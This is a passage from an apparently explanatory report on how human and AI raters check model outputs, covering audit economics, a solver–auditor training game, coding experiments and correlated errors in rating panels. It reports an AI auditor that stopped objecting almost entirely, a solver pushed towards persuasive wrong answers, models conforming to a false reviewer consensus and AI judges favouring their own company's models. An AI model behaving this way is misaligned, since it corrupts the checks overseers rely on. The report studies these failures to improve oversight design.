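The examples so far have treated a check as a single job that takes ten minutes. Lijo's paper also has a formula for a rater who can stop at any time. It assumes that the rater searches steadily, so that the chance of finding a fault within *V* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The first few minutes are the most productive, and no search is ever quite complete. If a wrong approval costs *H* and repairing a fault costs *R*, both in minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds

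*p*† = *κ* / (*H* − *R*).

Above that rate, a rater who bears all the costs should check for *κ* × ln(*p*/*p*†) minutes. The share of outputs that are bad but approved is then *p*†, whatever the model's error rate. A better model therefore saves the rater time but does not reduce the number of wrong approvals, until it is so good that the rater should stop checking.

In the example, a ten-minute check finds 80% of faults, which makes *κ* about 6.2 minutes. At $30 an hour, $1,000 of harm equals the cost of 2,000 minutes of the rater's time, so with no repair cost *p*† is about 0.31%. A rater should spend 17 minutes on each output when 5% are bad and three minutes when 0.5% are. In both cases, the rater misses about three bad outputs for every 1,000 outputs checked.

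A rater who trusts the model too much loses more than one who trusts it too little. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and the rater believes it is 0.5%. The rater saves $7 of time per output but lets through $28 more harm, a net loss of about $21. If the rater instead believes the rate is 50%, the extra checking costs $7 per output and prevents about $3 of harm, a net loss of about $4.

The AI reviewer did not follow this formula and nearly always checked everything or nothing. It could also find every error with nine lookups. The exact formula assumes a steady search, which suits a long document better than nine figures. A weaker prediction holds for any kind of search: underestimating the error rate never leads a rater to check more or let fewer errors through. The experiment agrees with this.

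Lijo also calculates how many audits would justify not checking. An organisation that audits a random sample of about 3/*p*† outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*†. In the original example, where a ten-minute check stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.625%, the organisation would need about 480 clean audits in a row, at a cost of $9,600. It would have to repeat the audits for a different kind of task, and probably after any substantial change to the model.

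### When the model and its rater learn together

This report has so far treated the model's error rate as fixed. But if a developer trains the model against the rater that judges it, the error rate can depend on how often the rater checks. Agarwal and colleagues study this with a game between a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, an AI rater that decides whether to check each answer.

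A wrong but persuasive answer brings the solver some extra reward, Ω, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that look good. If the auditor checks the answer and exposes it, the solver loses an amount *g*, the gap between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one. Training pushes the solver towards honest answers when the auditor's checking rate times *g* is greater than Ω, and towards wrong ones when it is less. The two balance when the auditor checks a share

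Ω / *g*

of the answers. With Ω = 2 and *g* = 5, that share is 40%.

The auditor earns a reward for each wrong answer it catches, pays a cost for each check and loses points for each false alarm. It has a reason to check only if wrong answers are common enough. Its own rewards balance when the share of wrong answers is

(cost of a check + charge for a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + charge for a false alarm).

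If a check reduces the rater's reward by 1, a catch adds 10 and false alarms carry no penalty, this share is 10%. When both conditions hold, the game is in a mixed equilibrium, and neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

Suppose the developer doubles the solver's penalty gap from 5 to 10, hoping to make it more honest. Auditing falls from 40% to 20%, and the solver still gives wrong answers 10% of the time. The larger penalty discourages wrong answers at first, but then the auditor finds fewer of them and checks less, until the solver has as much incentive to give wrong answers as before. To halve the error rate, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards, for example by setting the reward for a catch at 20.

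The earlier calculation took the 5% error rate as given and worked out the bonus, $125 for each fault caught. If the model adapts to the rater, the bonus instead determines the error rate, which moves to 5% with a $125 bonus and 2.5% with a $250 bonus. This applies only to errors that training can make more or less common, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance, and not to failures on problems the model couldn't solve under any reward scheme.

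Economists call this result the paradox of penalties and have long known it from games about police and offenders. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people inspected less when penalties were larger, as the theory predicts. But the larger penalties also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts, so they may be more useful than the paradox implies.

Two learning models may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose the auditor checks slightly less than 40% of answers. Wrong answers then bring the solver more reward, so they become more common. Training pushes the auditor to check more, and it may go well past 40% before wrong answers become rare again. Most checks then find nothing, so the auditor cuts back. At the equilibrium, each side earns the same whatever it does, so nothing in the game pulls the two models directly towards it. Agarwal and colleagues say that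 training is generally not drawn to the equilibrium, although they illustrate this with a diagram of each side's best moves rather than a proof. Whether the swings grow, persist or fade depends on how the models learn.

### The coding experiments

Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, either wrote one test that a faulty program should fail or declined to object. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measured the results and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. The controller ranked correct programs above caught errors, caught errors above refusals, and refusals above uncaught errors.

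They compared this with training the solver alone, training both models with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and keeping the controller's default set of rewards throughout. The table shows how often the solver produced a wrong program on held-out tasks, as a share of all its attempts and refusals.

| Training method | Wrong programs after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
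| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, and the solver tended to decline tasks it was more likely to fail. When the researchers forced it to attempt the held-out tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when it had to attempt every task. On a separate benchmark, it produced wrong programs on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it declined so often that it also solved fewer of those tasks and scored lower than the untrained model on the researchers' own measure.

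The run with default rewards is the most interesting for anyone designing an AI rater, because its auditor almost entirely stopped checking. Partway through training, it declined to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver improving, which left the auditor less to find. Their model works that way, but the explanation fits this run poorly, because about 60% of the solver's held-out answers were still wrong programs.

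The reward table may explain this more simply. The auditor earned 1 point for catching a fault, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an invalid test. It lost nothing for not objecting to a faulty program. An auditor whose tests caught a fault 40% of the time and were invalid 20% of the time would at best break even, so approving everything was safer. Once the auditor had stopped objecting, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1 points, the same as declining to answer, so the solver lost nothing by guessing.

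It is less clear that the rewards had to adapt to the results. The controller used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times over the 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical. The baselines included neither a random rotation, which might have worked equally well, nor a run that kept one of the other seven sets throughout. Some of those seven penalized the auditor for staying silent about a fault. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

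Agarwal and colleagues also describe a safeguard that they did not test in these experiments. A trusted judge would examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes, and the models could not know in advance which ones. If the judge found a fault in a passed answer, both the solver and the auditor would be penalized. This is the random audit described in earlier sections, and it means that an auditor that approves everything risks a penalty. If the judge examines 10% of the passed answers, the developer has to count each of them ten times when estimating the overall error rate, because the judge examines all the flagged answers.

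### Do AI raters loaf in groups?

People make less effort when others share the work. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report that AI models do too. Their experiment collected 22,500 responses from three leading models, but it mostly measures something other than this effect.

Each model had to find an identification number by following three linked facts through a long list of log entries. The prompt began with a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess. In some conditions, it also said that a team of other AI models would review the answer and correct any errors. When the team had two or more members, the prompt added that its members had already agreed on the wrong number. The team did not exist, and the tested model was answering the question, not rating an answer.

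The task appeared within text from GAIA (questions for AI assistants), SWE-bench (software problems) or MultiChallenge (conversations). The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and text | No reviewers | One reviewer, no opinion | Two reviewers, agreed on the wrong answer | Five reviewers, agreed on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
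| GPT-5.4, MultiChallenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MultiChallenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MultiChallenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

If the models loafed because somebody else would check their work, even a single reviewer should have lowered accuracy. In eight of the nine rows, adding one changed accuracy by four percentage points or less. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt claimed that reviewers had agreed on a wrong answer, which is evidence of conformity. Shehata and Li reach much the same conclusion about the cause but still call the result loafing. Their "loafing rate" is the share of responses that adopted the wrong number,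 and a model can adopt it after doing all the work.

GPT-5.4 seems to have done this on the SWE-bench text. With five reviewers, it still cited much of the evidence for the right answer in its written reasoning, but only 37% of its answers were correct. Accuracy also tended to recover as the group grew from two reviewers to five, whereas diffusion of responsibility would predict a further fall. This comparison is imperfect because the larger groups contained different mixes of models. Accuracy was also sensitive to small details of the prompt, and could change by as much as 24 points when the same two reviewers were named in a different order.

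GPT-5.4's result on MultiChallenge is the exception. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when there was a single reviewer who had expressed no opinion, but it adopted the wrong number in only 7% of responses. It may have stopped doing the task, which would be much closer to loafing. Its written reasoning doesn't show whether this happened, because the model wrote out almost none of its working even when it was alone and nearly always right.

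A better test would be to tell a model that two or five others will check the same output, without mentioning their opinions, and measure how much the model looks up. Shehata and Li had no such condition, since their groups of two or more always agreed on the wrong answer. They cite other work in which adding AI agents brought diminishing returns, but that can happen because the agents make the same mistakes, even if none of them works less.

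The behaviour of Lijo's reviewer suggests that an AI rater may free-ride for a more ordinary reason, which is that few errors are left to find. If the reviewer is told in its prompt that 10% of drafts contain an error and that an earlier reviewer has removed 80% of the bad ones, about 2% of the remaining drafts are bad. It usually checked nothing at that error rate, so the low rate alone would probably lead it to leave the work to the earlier reviewer. An organisation that wants independent checks from several AI raters can avoid both problems by not telling any of them about the others or their votes.

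### Human raters who use AI

A human rater can also hand the work to an AI system without saying so. Cox reported that several contractors lost their work on OpenAI's models for doing this, but these were only the people who were caught, and the true rate is difficult to measure. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, who analysed the language of reviews at AI conferences. They estimated that a meaningful share of recent reviews showed signs of AI use, and found that reviewers who used AI took less part in discussions with authors. Their method needs text to analyse, which a vote to approve doesn't provide, so the people who hand over the simplest ratings are the hardest to detect.

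Hakobyan models what happens to academic peer review as AI-written reports become more convincing. Reviewers differ in how costly they find real work, and each one chooses whether to decline an invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI report. Accepting is a nuisance, worth *R*, which is negative. A good report earns the reviewer recognition worth *ψ*, and an AI report earns a share *γ* of that, depending on how plausible it looks. Submitting an AI report is better than declining once

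*R* + *ψ* × *γ* ≥ 0, or *γ* ≥ −*R* / *ψ*.

In Hakobyan's illustration, *R* is −0.08 and *ψ* is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.32. Below it, only people willing to do the work accept, so every report is real. Everybody accepts above the threshold, and the share of reviewers doing real work drops at once from 100% to 12.5%.

At the threshold, all the conscientious reviewers still read the papers, but a much larger number of people who would previously have declined now accept papers and don't read them. The journal's editors see this as an improvement because more people are willing to review. If AI reports become even more convincing, some of the conscientious reviewers also stop reading.

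The drop is abrupt because everyone in the model finds it equally easy to submit an AI report and equally tiresome to accept work. Real people differ in both respects, so the change would probably be more gradual. The figures are illustrative, not estimated from data. Unlike the reviewers in the model, paid raters have a fee as a reason to accept work whether or not AI can do it, so their important choice is between doing the work themselves and delegating it to AI.

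Hakobyan recommends that the journal accept fewer papers before the threshold, and that after it the journal try to detect AI reports and accept more papers. Authors in the model spend effort polishing their papers to beat each other, and polish influences only reviewers who read the papers. Removing AI reports therefore makes polish more valuable and leaves authors worse off. The model requires the journal to compensate them, which it does by accepting more papers. An organisation that rates model outputs has no such authors to compensate, so it doesn't have this reason to approve more outputs.

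Detecting AI reports is more useful for deterring reviewers from submitting them than for removing them afterward. Hakobyan assumes that the journal discards AI reports after reviewers have made their choices, and that reviewers do not anticipate this. If only 12.5% of reports are real and the journal detects half of the others, 78% of the reports it keeps are still AI reports. Under the same equations, if reviewers knew about the detection in advance and faced a small penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of detection would raise the threshold at which an AI system is convincing enough to be worth using from 0.32 to 0.84, which would rule out many more systems.

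### What delegation does to audits

Scoring votes in an audit does not reveal whether a person or a machine produced them. Suppose a rater in the example can paste each output into an AI tool and copy its verdict. This takes one minute of the rater's time, worth 50 cents. The tool catches 60% of bad outputs and rejects no good ones. The organisation still audits one output in ten and charges $1,250 for a wrong approval.

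| What the rater does | Time | Expected penalties | Total cost to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | $0 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Checks every output | $5.00 | $1.25 | $6.25 |
| Copies the tool's verdict | $0.50 | $2.50 | $3.00 |

The penalty was just large enough to stop raters from approving everything, but it now leads them to use the tool. A rater's own check catches 20 percentage points more of the faults than the tool does and costs $4.50 more, so the organisation would have to raise the penalty to $4,500 to make a personal check worthwhile for the rater. The organisation would want the personal check because the additional catches prevent $10 of harm per output.

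If the tool caught more than 71% of bad outputs, the organisation would lose this reason to object, because replacing the tool with a personal check would prevent too little extra harm to justify the cost. The organisation would then do better to run the tool itself than to pay someone $5 to spend a minute on it. It might still want both checks if people find faults that the tool misses.

Some of the evidence recommended earlier also becomes weaker. Written reasons are a poor sign that the rater did the work when the tool can write them, and a capable tool may even find the page and line that support a figure. Planted errors are also less useful, because a rater who copies a tool that catches 60% of them has about a 60% chance of passing the test that required 12 catches out of 20.

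An organisation can restore much of the difference by running the common AI tools on its planted errors first and using only the errors they miss. A rater who copies a tool's verdict then catches almost none of them. If people who check still catch 80%, the $125 bonus again pays almost entirely for real checking. Errors that the tools miss will become harder to find as the tools improve, and people may catch fewer of them too. The organisation should also keep testing with ordinary errors, or its raters could learn to look only for the kind that the tools miss.

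## Correlated errors in rating panels

The panel calculations so far assume that raters miss faults independently, so a second check catches 80% of what the first missed. But real raters tend to miss the same faults, so their votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes would. A second careful check can then be worth less than it costs, in which case a rater who skips it may be acting in the organisation's interest.

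### Where shared errors come from

Some faults are hard for everyone to find. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that one radiologist found 63.9% of cancers on average, while two found 68.6%. The second radiologist found only about 13% of the cancers the first had missed, but would have found about 64% of them if their misses had been independent. Some of the remaining cancers may have been barely visible on the image.

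People also make the same mistakes because they know similar things. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide independently tend to rely on similar information or process it in similar ways, and that social influence makes this worse. Written guidelines can have the same effect. If the guidelines require every rater to compare figures with the source but don't mention omissions, the whole panel will probably miss omissions.

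Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

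*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models' errors correlate because the models have overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably exaggerate how much the models' flaws overlap, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who correctly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

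An AI rater can also share errors with the model it reviews. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model to grade the answers of other models. These raters overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Some gave especially inflated ratings to models from their own company.

Raters who copy their verdicts from the same AI tool all miss what it misses, so a second vote adds no information. But sharing a tool does not always make people's errors more alike. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during the task raised participants' average accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% and reduced the errors they had in common. The tool may have corrected mistakes that many of them would otherwise have made.

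### Measuring shared misses

Agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two good raters agree mostly by being right. An organisation has to know which outputs are bad and compare which of them each rater misses. The usual measure is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, with a one for each miss. If each rater misses a share *m* of bad outputs and both miss a share *b*, it is

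*φ* = (*b* − *m*²) / (*m* × (1 − *m*)).

In the example, *m* is 0.2. If two raters' misses are independent, they both miss the same 4% of bad outputs, and *φ* is zero. If they both miss the same 14%, *φ* is 0.1 / 0.16 = 0.625.

If the organisation wants to know about misses, the calculation should include only bad outputs. Raters in the example never err on good outputs, so all their errors fall on the same 5% of the work, and even independent misses produce a correlation of 0.19 over all outputs. Studies differ in which items they include, so their correlations are only roughly comparable.

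### The effective number of votes

Suppose *k* raters have errors with the same variance, *σ*², and an average correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

*σ*² / *k* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*).

With *n* independent raters, it would be *σ*² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*).

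The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

| Raters | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| 32 | 4.44 | 2.39 | 1.63 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

When raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second and third raters together add the equivalent of 0.67 independent votes, and the next six add only 0.47. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 in a pool of 13 AI raters, which limits a panel to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2 independent votes. Its results improved little beyond about three raters.

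### Nine models and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine leading models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

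The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94% of pairs in the main task. The estimate allows for some pairs being harder than others, as measured by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall, but it could explain more, because models may find different pairs hard than people do.

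Weighting the models' votes by accuracy, or estimating each model's tendencies from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli estimates that ten human answers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. This comparison probably overstates how independent people's errors are. Kohli drew the ten answers at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, which hides any mistakes that particular people make repeatedly. The majority answer of those same people was also treated as the right one, so an error that most of them shared would count as correct.

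Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise on the same three tasks with 32 models. By the same measure, the larger panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine. They also estimated that between 2.3 and 3.8 people would match the full spread of human answers as closely as the panel did, and projected that adding any number of similar models would raise this figure to 4.0 at most.

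Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a higher figure in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had five smaller models, each used with two different prompts, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation among these ten raters was 0.206, which makes them worth 3.51 independent votes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56, and the three were worth only 1.41 votes.

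The three leading models were still much better raters than the ten-vote panel. Their majority vote was right on 93% of 400 comparisons, while the panel's was right on 60%, partly because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong. The effective number of votes measures how much a panel's errors overlap, not how many it makes, so an organisation can't choose a panel well by this number alone.

Ignoring the overlap can also lead an organisation to misjudge which of two AI systems is better. Ten raters who judge 100 pairs of answers cast 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. For one type of question, Hossain and colleagues found that 28% of samples showed a statistically significant difference only if the test treated the votes as independent. Counting each pair once avoids this mistake.

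### The error left in a very large majority

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied a task closer to that of the raters in this report. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

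In their model, each AI rater forms an impression of an output that combines a component common to all raters with one of its own:

impression = √*ρ* × common component + √(1 − *ρ*) × own component.

The rater approves if the impression falls on the favourable side of a cutoff. In a large panel, the raters' own components cancel out, but the common one remains. If a single rater catches a share *d* of bad outputs, the share that gets past the majority of an infinitely large panel is

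Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*d*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When Li and Hai asked the same model several times, the typical correlation between its impressions was almost exactly 1, so taking the majority of three answers achieved almost nothing. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.6. With that correlation and the example's catch rate of 0.8, a majority vote of infinitely many raters would miss 14% of bad outputs, compared with 20% for a single rater. The extra raters would prevent about $3 of harm per output, less than the cost of one more check.

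The correlation varied widely between pairs of models. Li and Hai calculate that if each rater is right 80% of the time, between 21% and 90% of a single rater's errors would remain after a majority vote of infinitely many raters, across the middle 90% of their estimates. They could not estimate a correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything.

Li and Hai then asked how many approvals a panel should require. They measured the loss from wrong rejections and wrong approvals, weighting the two differently, and chose thresholds on half the items before testing them on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Using the weights to choose the threshold, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77.

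About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, which an organisation can do without measuring correlations. Using the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but the average benefit was small. The tests used new items from the same four collections, so the gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

### What panels still offer

A panel can beat its typical member even when it doesn't beat its best one. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 percentage points below their majority vote. So an organisation may reasonably want a panel if it doesn't know which rater is best. To find the best rater, it needs outputs whose quality it already knows.

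If an organisation knows which panel member is best, a majority vote will seldom beat that member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested every panel of three from 30 models on professional knowledge, and the majority beat the strongest member in only 10% of them. Yet in every panel, another member was right on at least one question that the strongest got wrong. A majority vote can reject many such correct answers. In the Colombian law study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best model was right on 90.5% and the majority of 15 models on 84.3%.

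*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon where a panel did better. The panel combined seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported claims about colour, weight and other attributes. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the majority matched the final labels 95.0% of the time and no single combination of model and prompt did better. These results are somewhat biased in the panel's favour, because an expert reviewed a label only if the panel disagreed with the original one or the label fell into a small audit. For the remaining labels, the panel's agreement helped to decide which ones counted as right.

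Human panels also gain accuracy from voting. In *Tool and Trainer?*, participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 75.6% of the time.

### What a second check is worth

If a rater has missed a fault, the chance that a second rater with the same catch rate finds it is *d* × (1 − *φ*). In the example, the second check is therefore worth

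*p* × (1 − *d*) × *d* × (1 − *φ*) × harm = $8 × (1 − *φ*).

If the two raters' misses are independent, a second check catches 80% of what the first rater missed and is worth $8. If their misses have a correlation of 0.625, it catches 30% and is worth $3, which is $2 less than it costs the organisation. The second check pays for itself only if the correlation is below 0.375.

Studies have found similar results for AI raters. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured the correlation between the misses of three small models on false claims made by changing a number or name in a true one. The correlation was 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names, which would make the second check in the example worth $4.78 and $5.06, respectively. But whether to add a second check depends heavily on its price. Zhou and Lin put the cost of an AI check at about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so a second one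 can pay for itself even if it rarely finds anything new.

A second check can also be worthwhile if a wrong approval would do great harm. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist examined 99,013 mammograms without knowing the first one's verdict. The first radiologist had found 616 cancers and the second found 82 more, about one for every 1,200 mammograms. The second radiologist also recalled 530 women in whom screening then found no cancer. Many health services would accept this trade-off. In the example, a second check with a correlation of 0.625 pays for itself once a wrong approval does more than about $1,700 of harm.

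If the harm is $1,000, a second rater who knows that a colleague checks everything and misses the same faults would be sensible to skip the check. A rater who is scored individually would still check, so the organisation would pay for $5 of work to prevent $3 of harm.

Under shared liability, a correlation of 0.625 would raise the penalty needed to make two raters check everything from $6,250 each to about $16,700. A penalty that high would only force raters to do work that the organisation is better off without.

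A rater still has no excuse for skipping a check that colleagues may also be skipping, because checking an output that nobody has read is worth $40. The organisation should therefore decide which checks are redundant instead of leaving raters to guess. It could assign one rater to each output and have a second rater either read outputs that nobody has checked or look for a different kind of fault.

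### What unanimity can hide

Unanimous approval is good evidence of quality if raters check and their misses are independent, but correlated misses weaken that evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions, compared with about once in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5. Real panels also make correlated errors. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

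Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an output is good than approval with one dissenter. Li and Hai show that this can happen when raters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad outputs than on good ones. Suppose each of five raters independently approves a good output 90% of the time. Among bad outputs, 30% fool all five raters, and each rater independently approves the rest 10% of the time. If 5% of all outputs are bad, about one in 38 outputs with five approvals is bad, compared with about one in 20,000 with four. One objection suggests that the output is not among those that fool all five raters.

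Many organisations send an output for further review only when raters disagree. Zhou and Lin point out that this can never catch a fault that all the raters missed. In their tests, the three models unanimously approved 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names, even after Zhou and Lin excluded claims that a stronger model also failed to reject. These rates were 3 and 18 times, respectively, what would be expected if the models had missed errors independently.

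Raters who approve everything unread also always agree with each other. Their ordinary votes are hard to distinguish from those of careful raters with shared blind spots, but planted errors can reveal the difference. The table compares two raters in the example under three conditions, each tested with 100 planted errors.

| | Both check, independent misses | Both check, correlation of 0.625 | Neither checks |
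|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on ordinary outputs | 98.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Planted errors each rater catches | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Planted errors both raters miss | 4 | 14 | 100 |
| Share of one rater's misses that the other catches | 80% | 30% | 0% |

Each rater's catch rate on planted errors shows whether they check, and the overlap between raters' misses shows whether a second check adds anything. The correlation between misses would not reveal unchecked approval on its own. A rater who misses every planted error has the same score on every item, which leaves the phi coefficient undefined, so the worst rater on the panel could drop out of the average correlation.

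Measuring how much two raters' misses overlap takes more planted errors than catching a rater who never checks. With 20 planted errors, a diligent rater misses only about four, too few to show whether a colleague tends to miss the same ones. With 100, the rater misses about 20. An equally diligent colleague would catch about 16 of those if the two raters' misses were independent, but only about six if the colleague had a 70% chance of missing each error the first rater missed.

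Two raters may miss the same errors because they share a blind spot or because they skip checking the same outputs, such as the longest ones. To find out which, the organisation can mix the outputs whose errors both raters missed with some good outputs and watch the raters check them all. Raters who now find the errors were probably skipping those checks before. Raters who still miss them need better guidance or evidence, and a larger penalty would not help.

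Average correlation can also mislead when only part of the panel fails. Hossain and colleagues simulated a growing bias among some of the ten raters, who favoured an answer because of its position on the page. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 independent votes instead of 3.4. An organisation should therefore also count the planted errors that get past the whole panel.

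### Choosing raters who miss different things

The best second rater is the one who catches the most errors that the first rater misses, even if another candidate catches more errors overall. Suppose the first rater misses 20 of 100 planted errors. One candidate catches 80 of the 100 but only six of those 20, so their check is worth $3. Another catches only 50 of the 100 but 14 of those 20, so their check is worth $7. The organisation should choose the second candidate if one rejection is enough to block an output and the candidate rarely rejects good outputs.

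Choosing models from different companies is a simple but unreliable way to get raters that make different mistakes. It worked at Amazon, where three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. But in Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

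Mixing leading and smaller models may give a panel more variety. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of three leading models from different companies was more accurate on those comparisons, at 93.3%, but on a second dataset the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

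Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases, they found replacements that made the panel more accurate and its errors more varied. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate but duplicated each other's errors. This method raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and some of the improvement may be luck because the search chose and scored the panels on the same items.

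A panel can score as diverse because its members are often wrong. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* found that one diversity score rose almost exactly as average accuracy fell. After allowing for accuracy, the most reliable sign that voting would help less was that members failed on the same questions. An organisation can measure this directly.

Human and AI raters may complement each other, which would make a mixed panel more accurate than a panel of only one kind. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written medical cases and found that groups combining physicians and language models gave more accurate diagnoses than groups of only physicians or only language models. The advantage would shrink if the physicians consulted the same language models before giving their opinions.

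Giving the same raters better evidence can help more than replacing them. When Zhou and Lin gave their three models trusted reference texts, the models no longer unanimously approved any of the false claims with altered numbers or names. In a set of 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three models approved fell from ten to zero, although their remaining misses were still correlated. The references came from the datasets and directly contradicted many of the false claims, so results with ordinary search would probably be worse.

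An organisation also has to repeat these measurements when the type of error changes. Zhou and Lin began with obviously self-contradictory claims, which their models seldom approved, and found no reason to supply references. When they switched to claims with altered numbers, the same panel wrongly approved 43% of them. Planting errors of the new type would have revealed the problem, which the original test could not detect.
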